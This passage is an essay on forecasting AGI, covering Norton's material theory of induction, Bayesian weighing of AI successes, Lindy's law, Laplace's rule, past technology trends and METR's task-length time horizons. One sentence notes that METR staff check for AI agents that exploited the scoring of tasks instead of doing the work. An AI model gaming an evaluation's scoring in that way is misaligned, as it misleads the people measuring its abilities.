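The philosopher of science John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, offers a general account of why some inductions work. He begins with two that have the same form:

- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

When chemists publish a melting point for an element such as bismuth, they generalize from a few samples. A few are enough because samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties. The same inference about wax is weak however many samples we melt, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which can melt at different temperatures. John Stuart Mill wrote in the nineteenth century that anyone who could explain why one instance is sometimes enough, while countless instances are sometimes not,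 would have solved the problem of induction.

According to Norton, facts about the subject, rather than the form of the argument, justify an induction. He calls such a fact a material postulate. For bismuth, it is that elements are generally uniform in their physical properties. Exceptions to this uniformity help us judge how far to trust the inference. Sulfur, for instance, comes in several forms with different melting points.

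Norton argues that we can't rescue a universal rule by restricting it to uniform things, because without mentioning particular facts about bismuth and wax, we can only define "uniform" as "suitable for this kind of induction," which is circular. He replies similarly to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who proposed that we may generalize about green things but not grue ones because "green" names a natural kind. Scientists use their current theories to find out which kinds are natural, so Quine's proposal also depends on facts about the world.

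On this account, inductions improve when people learn more about the subject. Before modern chemistry, it was hard to know which properties of a substance would be the same in every sample. Chemists kept using the same form of inference, but once they could tell elements and compounds from mixtures, a few measurements supported conclusions that had been guesses before.

Whether past successes in AI support a forecast depends on whether intellectual tasks are more like samples of bismuth or samples of wax. People group these tasks together because humans do all of them by thinking, but the tasks may differ in whatever determines whether a model can learn them. A few successes could justify a forecast about the rest if one general ability underlies all the tasks and current training produces it. But if the tasks need several different abilities, even many successes in mathematics and programming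 may be weak evidence that a model can learn to manage people.

Narrower inductions are better justified. AI has proved hard theorems, and other theorems resemble them in being hard and having proofs that developers can check automatically. The inference from past theorems to future ones is therefore fairly strong, even though theorems differ in difficulty. The inference from theorems to all intellectual work is justified only if something else is also true, for instance that gains on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that nobody can score automatically.

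Norton sees a practical advantage in identifying the fact an induction depends on, because we can then investigate that fact. When the risk of error lies in a general rule like "expect more of the same," we can hardly estimate it, let alone reduce it.

#### The regress of supporting facts

One objection to Norton's theory is that if a fact has to license every induction, we must already know that fact, and we presumably learned it by another induction, which needed its own licensing fact. Worrall (2010), in *For universal rules, against induction*, argues that even local inductions depend on general principles, and that the need to justify those principles brings back the problem of induction. Tom Kelly raised the objection by imagining people who have made many observations but have not yet drawn an induction from them. Their first induction would need a licensing fact that goes beyond their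 observations, and they don't yet know any such fact.

In 2003 Norton replied that tracing the support for a fact only repeats ordinary scientific reasoning, and that the chain of support might end in brute facts of experience. Worrall objected that such facts would presumably be about particular cases, so scientists would still have to assume something general without support.

Norton gives a better answer in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*. Investigators may provisionally assume the fact that licenses an induction, draw conclusions with its help, and look for support for it later. If they can't find any, they have to give up the conclusions. The support need not come from something more general, because in a mature science results from different areas support one another. His example is the conservation of energy. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann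 von Helmholtz went through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents. In each case, when one capacity for work disappeared, another took its place. Separate experiments supported each result, and later work in each field strengthened the case for the others.

A skeptic can still ask what supports the whole network, so Norton probably has not fully answered Hume. But his reply is enough for forecasting, where nobody doubts physics and AI at the same time. Worrall also recommends starting from hypotheses and testing what follows from them, although he does not consider this induction.

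By this standard, forecasters may assume for now that the remaining intellectual tasks resemble the ones AI has mastered, but they must then support that assumption with something other than the run of successes. Otherwise they reason in a circle, like a psychic in a passage Norton quotes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. When someone doubts the psychic's predictions, he looks into his crystal ball and sees that crystal gazing works. Helmholtz could draw support from half a dozen fields that had developed largely separately. Research on why AI training generalizes is much younger and has no comparable support.

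### How much each success counts

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how strongly a success supports a hypothesis. It uses odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Let the hypothesis be that current methods suffice for AGI. After AI succeeds at some task,

new odds = old odds × (chance of success if current methods suffice ÷ chance of success if they don't).

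The rule needs both chances, and Norton stresses that they have to come from facts about the subject. His example is the hypothesis that all swans are white. If it is true, the next swan is certain to be white, but we learn nothing from seeing a white swan until we estimate how likely that sighting would be if some swans were not white. People arguing about AI usually leave out the corresponding estimate of how likely the successes would have been if current methods could not lead to AGI. Benson-Tilsen was asking Demski for this estimate when he urged him to construct other plausible explanations for the successes.

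All the numbers in the rest of this section are invented. Suppose each of 20 tasks was 90% likely to be solved if current methods suffice for AGI and 85% likely if they don't. Each success then multiplies the odds that current methods suffice by 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06. If the successes are independent, all 20 multiply the odds by about 1.06^20, or roughly 3. The table compares this with other cases for someone who initially gives current methods a 20% chance of sufficing.

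| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| One success, 90% against 85% | 1.06 | 21% |
| 20 such successes, all independent | 3.1 | 44% |
| 20 such successes, five from each of four causes | 1.26 | 24% |
| 20 such successes, all from one shared cause | 1.06 | 21% |
| One success, 50% against 5% | 10 | 71% |

A shared cause makes later successes weaker evidence that current methods suffice for AGI, because the first success already leads us to expect them. Suppose AI systems solved all 20 tasks because each came with plenty of worked examples. Once they had solved one task for that reason, they were almost certain to solve the other 19, whether or not current methods suffice for AGI. The 20 successes therefore provide roughly as much evidence as one.

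In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin showed that roughly a dozen different experimental methods gave about the same value for Avogadro's number, which fixes the size of atoms. As Norton notes, this agreement would have been astonishing if atoms did not exist. By contrast, developers produced AI's successes in subjects as different as law exams, programming and contest mathematics with much the same training methods, often in a single model. These successes are probably much closer to having one shared cause than 20 independent ones.

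Failures are also evidence. With the same numbers, a failure is 10% likely if current methods suffice and 15% likely if they don't, so it multiplies the odds that they suffice by two-thirds. One failure then cancels about seven independent successes, so someone who lists only the successes can easily get the wrong answer.

The success in the last row of the table is as much evidence as about 40 independent successes of the first kind. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would be very unlikely to pass it. In Norton's everyday example, if a new bulb fixes a lamp that does not work, the old bulb was almost certainly to blame, because a new bulb would hardly ever fix any other fault. Failing a severe test also counts against the hypothesis. If AI had failed the task in the last row, the odds would have fallen by nearly half, and our forecaster's probability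 would have dropped from 20% to 12%.

A success can be surprising without being a severe test. The Riemann proof came years before forecasters expected it, but the rule compares how likely the proof was under each hypothesis. If a proof in 2026 was 2% likely under either one, the odds should not change. Someone who accepts the narrow description can say that a formal proof was always to be expected from current methods and only came early. To treat the proof as strong evidence for AGI, one has to argue that it would have been much less likely if those methods had a limit somewhere short of AGI.

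### The missing update

If current methods don't suffice, the chance of success depends largely on what the task requires. Before AI does a task, we may believe that only a generally intelligent system could do it. Benson-Tilsen thinks that when AI then does it, we rightly conclude that the system is more generally intelligent than we expected. But he says people fail to also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than we had thought. He calls this the missing update, and chess is the classic example.

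We can combine both conclusions in one calculation. Suppose we start with a 20% probability that current methods suffice for AGI and, separately, a 90% probability that some task requires general intelligence. If current methods suffice, AI has a 50% chance of succeeding at the task within the year. If they don't, AI can succeed only if the task doesn't require general intelligence, and then its chance is also 50%, so its overall chance is 10% of 50%, or 5%. The last row of the table shows these figures.

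When AI succeeds at the task, the probability that current methods suffice rises from 20% to 71%, and the probability that the task never required general intelligence rises from 10% to 36%.

The second change determines how we should treat the next success. Suppose AI masters another task with the same requirements. The probability should stay at 71%, because the new success was 50% likely on either hypothesis. If current methods don't suffice, the first success has already shown that tasks of this sort can be done without general intelligence. Multiplying the odds by 10 again, which would give 96%, ignores the second change.

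Starting beliefs matter as well. Someone who initially thought the task had an even chance of being possible without general intelligence would put the chance of success without sufficient methods at 25% instead of 5%. The first success would only double the odds, raising the probability from 20% to 33%. So two people can see the same success, reason correctly, and still disagree widely about what it shows.

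Demski accepts something like the missing update. In 2016 he privately thought there was a 50% chance that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, could be the right approach to AGI. If it was, he expected the first AGI to be based on language and to have much more stored knowledge than ability to reason about new things. He now thinks his real confidence was lower, because he was surprised when it happened. He had also expected a machine this fluent to understand much more.

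He sees two explanations for the gap. One is that fluent conversation needs less understanding than people had assumed, which supports a longer timeline. The other is that the old expectation was right but the abilities are arriving one at a time, much as the first airplanes lacked most of what later ones had. In that case the rest would follow fairly soon, and forecasters would not have overlooked an update. Success in conversation is consistent with both explanations, so the evidence that could distinguish them is whether the other expected abilities arrive or keep failing to appear.

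#### Excuses after the fact

The main danger of the missing update is that a critic can use it to dismiss any AI success by saying that the task evidently did not need general intelligence. Demski compares Benson-Tilsen's arguments about creativity to "god-of-the-gaps" reasoning, in which people credit God with whatever science has not yet explained. He grants that people sometimes have good reasons to redraw the line between AI and human intelligence, but a critic can easily mistake a temporary gap for a fundamental limit.

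The record partly supports this complaint. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, describes how critics repeatedly claim that language models can never do something, and then the next version does it. The essay recommends skepticism toward such claims by default. The pattern is a good reason for that skepticism, but it is weaker evidence that current methods suffice for AGI, because many of the abilities that critics wrongly ruled out may have had a common cause, such as more data and larger models.

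The calculation also shows how an honest update differs from an excuse. A critic who gave AI a 5% chance before the test can't change that to 50% afterward and leave the odds unchanged. The success still multiplies the odds by 10, and only later successes of the same sort are weaker evidence. Benson-Tilsen's statement of the missing update includes both conclusions, so it is not an excuse as he wrote it, although others can use it as one.

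No one can apply the missing update forever, either. If AI came to do every intellectual task that people can do, it would be AGI, even if no single task turned out to need what critics call general intelligence. The missing update is therefore an argument about how much we can infer from a success about the remaining tasks, and it matters less as fewer tasks remain.

Making predictions in advance would prevent most of the excuses. Benson-Tilsen claims that a language model's concepts are fixed in a way that human concepts are not, so it will fail to recognize or use new analogies that ordinary people can handle easily. Demski asked what concrete predictions follow, and whether someone could build a benchmark of analogies, perhaps similar to ARC-AGI's visual puzzles. Such a benchmark could help, but once its puzzles were public, developers could train on similar ones with automatic scoring.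 A high score would then fit the narrow and broad descriptions equally well.

A better test would use kinds of analogy that the testers invent after training ends, and it would score each model once. Before the test, both sides would write down what counts as success, by what date, and how likely success is if current methods suffice for AGI and if they don't. They would also have to agree that the task requires the disputed ability, or the loser could deny this afterward. Benson-Tilsen's prediction about new mathematical concepts meets some of these conditions, but he and Demski would need to agree on who judges which concepts are interesting before it could settle anything between them.

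## How long trends last when their causes are poorly understood

Nobody fully understands why AI keeps improving, so anyone who extrapolates its progress has to judge how long a trend will last without knowing all of its causes. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposed a way to do this in May 2026. He was answering people who dismiss forecasts of advanced AI on the grounds that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, or S-curve. Alexander agrees that no process can grow forever. But we can't infer from this when growth will end, and AI could pass the level that worries people long before then.

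Alexander lists forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would slow. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to level off, but they kept falling. Energy analysts made the same mistake with solar power, and a team from the Wharton business school made it with AI in early 2026.

It is hard to see a bend coming from the data alone, as in the epidemic example. A logistic curve, the simplest S-curve, is 1% below the exponential it follows early on when it reaches 1% of its ceiling, and 10% below when it reaches 10%. Noisy measurements can easily hide a gap of that size, even though at the 10% point the exponential is little more than three doublings from the ceiling. Early estimates of the ceiling are therefore unreliable. The forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72%. *Making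 AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that internet use in the United States is now about 92% and still rising.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process that produces it. For people who don't understand the process, he recommends Lindy's law as the default.

### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Alexander explains it with two geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption within the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

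To turn the rule into probabilities, we need an assumption about how lifespans vary. Alexander uses a Pareto distribution, in which very long lifespans are rare but not negligible. In the version that gives his numbers, which has an exponent of 1, the chance that a trend lasts longer than x years is proportional to 1/x. Trends that last at least 20 years are then half as common as trends that last at least ten. If a trend has already lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is

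(1/(t + s)) ÷ (1/t) = t/(t + s).

Alexander counts the present AI trend from 2019, so it is seven years old. The chance that it lasts another two years is 7/(7+2), or 78%.

The formula gives 50% when s equals t, so the median further life of a trend is its present age. The mean is infinite because the chance of a very long further life shrinks too slowly to keep the average finite. Alexander says that a process will "on average" continue about as long as it already has, which is true here only of the median. For the mean further life to equal the present age, the exponent would have to be 2 rather than 1. The chance of lasting two more years would then be (7/9)², or 60%, and the chance of ending sooner would be 40% instead of 22%. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution means in the case of AI, so there is no obvious reason to prefer one exponent to the other.

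The result also depends on the date at which we start counting. The table uses the exponent of 1.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Median end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when deep learning began to win image-recognition contests | 14 years | 12.5% | 2040 |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT | 4 years | 33% | 2030 |
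| 2024, when reasoning models appeared and progress sped up | 2 years | 50% | 2028 |

Whether to start in 2024 or earlier depends on whether reasoning models changed the causes of progress or continued an older process. Choosing a start date therefore requires some of the knowledge about causes that the rule was supposed to replace.

Even with a fixed start date, the forecast is very wide. A seven-year-old trend has a 10% chance of ending within about nine months and a 10% chance of lasting another 63 years. Alexander counts any change in a trend's shape as an ending, so the 22% includes the chance that AI progress speeds up as well as the chance that it stalls.

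Alexander argues that people who say AI will never reach some alarming level should either model what drives progress or explain why they don't expect the trend to last as long as Lindy's law implies. This is fair, but Lindy's law also applies to people who expect AGI. If they think AGI needs ten more years of progress at the present rate, the chance that a seven-year-old trend changes first is 10/17, or 59%.

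### Gott's random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula in a different way in *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects* (1993). Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He had no reason to think that he had come at a special time, so he assumed that his visit was equally likely to fall at any point in the wall's life. There was a 50% chance that he had visited during the middle half of its life, in which case its remaining life would be between a third of its age and three times its age. That gave a range of two years and eight months to 24 years, and the wall fell 20 years after his visit.

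Suppose a trend has lasted t years, and let u be the fraction of its life that it has completed. The trend will last at least s more years if u is no greater than t/(t + s). If every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability of this is t/(t + s). This argument assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life, but not that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution.

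Gott warned that a wedding guest should not use the method to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guest is there specifically to see it begin. The method also fails when we know how long such things usually last. It would give a healthy six-year-old a 50% chance of dying by age 12.

People did not come across AI at a random moment either. Many started paying attention because the results had become impressive, and the audience has grown with the trend. If the number of observers doubled every year until the trend ended, about three-quarters of them would have started watching in its last two years. A typical observer would then be near the end of the trend, and Gott's formula would overestimate how long it had left. We don't know whether the audience will keep growing this way, but the example shows that choosing a random person is different from choosing a random date.

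### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a similar rule by counting trials instead of years. Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the first trial all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A given p produces n successes in a row with probability pⁿ. If we have seen n successes and no failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore

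∫pⁿ⁺¹dp ÷ ∫pⁿdp = (n + 1)/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After seven years of progress, the chance of an eighth is 8/9, and the chance of two more is 8/9 × 9/10, or 80%. If we count months instead, the chance of 24 more successes after 84 is 85/109, or 78%, the same as under Lindy's law.

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He took history to go back 5,000 years and calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, but added that anyone who knows the cause should be far more confident. The rule also requires the trials to be alike, and years of AI progress are not, since companies may greatly increase their spending on computing power in one year and run out of money in another.

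Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, adapted the rule to AGI in *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). Davidson treated every year of AI research since 1956 as a trial in which researchers could have built AGI but failed. Laplace's rule gives absurd results at the start of such a series, with a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of the field and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower first-trial probability, f. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

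1/(n + 1/f).

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson chose a central value of 1/300, based partly on how often people achieve ambitious technical goals. With that value, the 64 failures up to the end of 2020 implied about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule. Davidson also tried counting researchers' work or computing power as trials. Both were growing fast, so the coming years contained more trials than earlier ones. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

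These priors are "semi-informative" because they use facts about the research effort but leave out how capable AI systems had become. Davidson meant forecasters to start from them and then update on that evidence. The priors are now mainly of historical interest, because AI has improved so much since 2021. Legg's forecast of 65% by 2028 is for a less demanding kind of AGI than Davidson's, but most of the difference between their forecasts probably comes from the evidence Davidson left out.

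### Extrapolation tested on past technologies

Lindy's law and Laplace's rule use no data about technology. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well technological trends extrapolate. They collected cost records for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each product, they went back to earlier years, estimated the trend from the five yearly changes before each one, and projected it up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

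In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year moves the whole future path instead of causing a temporary deviation from a fixed line. For a forecast that reaches τ years ahead and uses m yearly changes, the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

measured in units of the technology's typical yearly shock, squared. The first τ comes from future shocks, which nobody can predict. The term τ²/m comes from estimating the slope slightly wrong, a mistake that grows with distance and shrinks with a longer record. The fraction at the front allows for having to estimate the size of the shocks from the same short record. Taking square roots gives the typical error, in yearly shocks:

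| Yearly changes in the record | 1 year ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

The actual errors grew with distance and shrank with longer records much as the formula predicts, although the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. One reason is that good and bad years tend to come in runs, so Farmer and Lafond added this to the model. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead. Still, simple extrapolation did well compared with some experts, who for several decades underestimated the future cost of nuclear power in the United States by a factor of about three.

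Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are harder to predict. The typical yearly shock is about three-quarters as large as the yearly improvement. If the cost of a product has halved every year for seven years, the typical error in a forecast ten years ahead is a factor of about 27, or nearly five years of progress at that rate. A forecast of when the product will reach a given price could easily be five years too early or too late, even if nothing unusual happens.

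AI's abilities are probably harder to forecast than costs because they have no natural unit. Farmer and Lafond had this difficulty with television sets, whose quality improved so much that the prices of sets from different years were no longer comparable.

#### Time or effort

Two years earlier, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, had compared six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts by a small margin. For most of the formulas, the square root of the error, on a logarithmic scale, grew by roughly 0.025 for each additional year ahead.

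The two laws performed similarly because production usually grew exponentially. Suppose a product gets 10% cheaper every year while total production doubles every three years. Cost then falls 27% with each doubling, so both laws fit perfectly. If production later slows to one doubling every six years, Moore's law still predicts a fall of 10% a year, but Wright's law predicts about 5%. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to tell which law would be right. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar one in the same direction.

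The studies show that trends often continue while the effort behind them keeps growing, but they hardly test what happens when that growth stops. This limits what they imply about AI. Demski's forecast depends on what happens then, since he expects growth in spending on computing power to run out around 2028.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* is well known for underestimating the growth of solar power. Annual installations grew rapidly, but the main scenario in each new edition started from the latest figures and projected that installations would stay near that level. The 2018 edition projected a decline to 90 gigawatts of new capacity a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

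For 2025, pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) reports an IEA count of 605 gigawatts, while RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* gives 664, a figure from the industry group SolarPower Europe. Both are about seven times what the IEA had projected for 2035.

In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey concluded that the IEA's scenarios treated government policy as the main cause of growth, and perhaps the only one. But the cost of solar panels had fallen by 20–25% with every doubling of total production. Even a constant rate of installation would therefore have made panels much cheaper, which should have led people to buy more. So the IEA erred partly because it relied on a poor account of the causes when a better one was available. But a review of the Outlooks from 1993 to 2022, described in pv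 magazine, found that their projections of total energy demand were largely accurate.

By 2026 solar deployment was no longer growing at the same rate every year, contrary to what Alexander writes. Growth in new installations fell from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* that in November 2026 the IEA expected 547 gigawatts of new capacity for the year, 14% less than in 2025. This time forecasters had been too optimistic. According to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026), the research company BloombergNEF had forecast 753 gigawatts for 2026 in early 2025 and 649 that December. By the end of November 2026 it expected 556.

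The main cause of the slowdown was a rule change in China. Solar producers there must now sell their electricity on the open market, for much less than before. Chinese grids had also struggled to absorb the supply, and about 9% of the country's solar output was wasted in January and February, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s world-beating solar industry is in turmoil*. A forecaster who followed China's power system could have seen reasons for a slowdown that did not show in an installation curve.

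Lindy's law would have been difficult to apply even here, where the data are good. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) calls the 2026 fall the first since 2018, but SolarPower Europe calls it the first in over 20 years. At the end of 2025, the law would therefore have given a 22% chance of a break within two years on the first record and about 9% on the second.

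Extending the trend also led to error, but by overestimating growth. Farmer and Lafond calculated that if solar energy kept growing by 42.5% a year, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They presented this as a simple extrapolation without error estimates. On that path, solar would have supplied around a tenth of all energy by 2025, but it supplied roughly 3% (a little over 8% of electricity). Solar grew far faster than the IEA had expected, but much more slowly than the old trend.

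*IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the IEA again expects fairly flat solar installations, with 3.6 terawatts of new capacity from 2026 to 2031, or about 600 gigawatts a year. The forecast resembles the agency's earlier ones that failed, but this time there is evidence of crowded grids and falling prices, so the earlier mistakes are not enough reason to reject it.

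### Airspeed records

The record speed of aircraft rose for 60 years, through several types of engine, and then nearly stopped.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Record (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston engine and propeller | 41 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston engine and propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet that works partly as a ramjet | 3,332 |
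| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet that works partly as a ramjet | 3,530 |

The airspeed record doubled about every eight years up to 1939 and every 11 years between 1945 and 1965. Since then it has risen by only 6%. Had it kept doubling every 11 years, it would now be around 140,000 km/h, five times the speed of a satellite in low orbit. In 1965 the trend was 59 years old, so under Lindy's law its chance of ending within five years would have been only 8%.

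Propellers lose efficiency when the tips of their blades approach the speed of sound. Engineers got past that limit by changing to jets, but at around three times the speed of sound the incoming air becomes dangerously hot for the engine. Alexander suggests that a good engineer could have calculated the heat limit, and that a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay to go beyond it. In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane, did fly faster, reaching 7,274 km/h, but a bomber had to carry it into the air. Nobody had enough use for a faster conventional aircraft to build one.

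The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technology as a whole advances in this way, through a "cascade of S-curves." Each technology levels off, but a better one replaces it, so the overall trend remains exponential. Modis replies that the overall trend is itself the middle of a larger S-curve. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil thinks he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off.

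Airspeed fits Kurzweil's account until 1965 and Modis's account afterward. For the overall trend to continue, someone has to want the next technology, pay for it, and get it working at about the time the old one reaches its limit. This has happened before, but each replacement faces its own technical and economic obstacles. Three types of engine are also a very small sample from which to predict a fourth.

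### Dennard scaling

Computer chips provide the clearest case of a trend that ended for a known physical reason. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. If the factor is 1.4, the transistor switches 1.4 times as fast, takes up half the area and uses half the power. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors and run 40% faster without getting hotter.

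Chip makers followed this recipe for about 30 years. Intel's 8080 processor of 1974 ran at 2 megahertz, and its fastest Pentium 4, in late 2004, ran at 3.8 gigahertz, or 1,900 times as fast. Clock speeds doubled a little more often than once every three years. At that rate, processors would now run at almost 1,000 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors reach about 6 gigahertz.

The recipe failed around 2005 because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and this leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts engineers cut from the voltage at which the transistor switches on. The lower end of that range depends on temperature and basic physics, so better manufacturing cannot get below it. The leakage was too small to matter at first, but after enough reductions it used a large share of a chip's power. Transistors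 could still shrink, but without lower voltages they produced more heat per square millimeter, so companies stopped raising the clock speed.

Under Lindy's law, this 29-year-old trend had a 6% chance in 2003 of ending within two years. An engineer who measured the leakage had good reason to put the chance much higher. But forecasting was hard even for people who knew the physics. Intel had hoped the Pentium 4 design would reach about 10 gigahertz.

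The number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about the same rate after 2005, and companies used the extra transistors to build several processors into each chip. The trend in clock speed stopped, so whether progress seemed to continue depended on which of the two a forecaster had measured.

### The trends we remember

Long trends are easier to remember than short ones, which makes trends in general seem more durable than they are. Suppose 1,000 trends have each lasted a year, and their lifespans follow Lindy's law. About 100 will last at least ten years, and about 20 will last at least 50. Historians will write mainly about those 20. Anyone who judges a new trend by the famous ones will overestimate its chances of lasting, because the comparison leaves out the other 980.

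Alexander's list of bad forecasts has a similar problem. He chose cases in which people predicted a slowdown too early, so we cannot tell from it how often such predictions are right. Farmer and Lafond mention two cases in which extrapolation would have failed. The growth of wind power changed abruptly around 1988, and a forecast of nuclear power based on its growth up to 1980 would have been far too optimistic. For a fair count, we would have to choose the trends and record the predictions before knowing how they turned out.

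Farmer and Lafond come closer to this, because they made forecasts for every year that their records allowed. But they excluded 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, crude oil and corn, because costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster in the past could not have known the whole record. If a product got cheaper for ten years and then became expensive again, it could be excluded, along with the forecasts that failed. Farmer and Lafond showed that their results barely change when they leave out a random half of the 53 remaining technologies, but this doesn't show how the results would change if the other 13 were included.

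Selection also affects the choice to extrapolate AI. AI's trends interest people because it has recently improved faster than almost anything else. When we pick the fastest of many technologies after seeing their records, some of its speed is probably luck, so we should expect somewhat slower progress afterward even if the causes stay the same. We should lower our forecasts most for measures with only a few years of data.

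## The trend in task length and how forecasts from it fared

The best-known trend in AI is in the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and it goes back only to 2019. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this trend and measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's chart of these horizons convinced many people that AI is advancing exponentially and helped start campaigns for a slowdown.

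### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks that a computer can score automatically, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, working as quickly as they can, and METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

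AI agents then attempt each task six to eight times. Each attempt passes or fails, and staff check for agents that exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, p is the AI's chance of success, and h and β are the values that fit the results best. When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. A larger β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which the same equation gives as h × (1/4)^(1/β).

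When METR first measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures imply a β of about 0.58 and together determine the whole curve.

| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% |
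| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

The curve is shallow, so a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon. If Opus 4.5 had a 55% chance on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes and β stayed the same, its horizon would be nearly seven hours.

The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

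Finally, METR plots each AI's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. METR does not use the release dates when it fits the curves for individual AIs, so the method does not assume exponential growth.

The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it would take a person, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work on its own. Agents usually finish much faster than a person would. The human times are for people who are new to the task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would need less time.

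### How fast the horizon doubles

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and measured 14 of the models again. METR gives these doubling times for the two sets, with 95% confidence intervals where it calculated them:

| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using old results for models before 2023 |
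| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth over a year. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year if it doubles every 196 days, 6.9 if every 131 days, and 17 if every 89 days.

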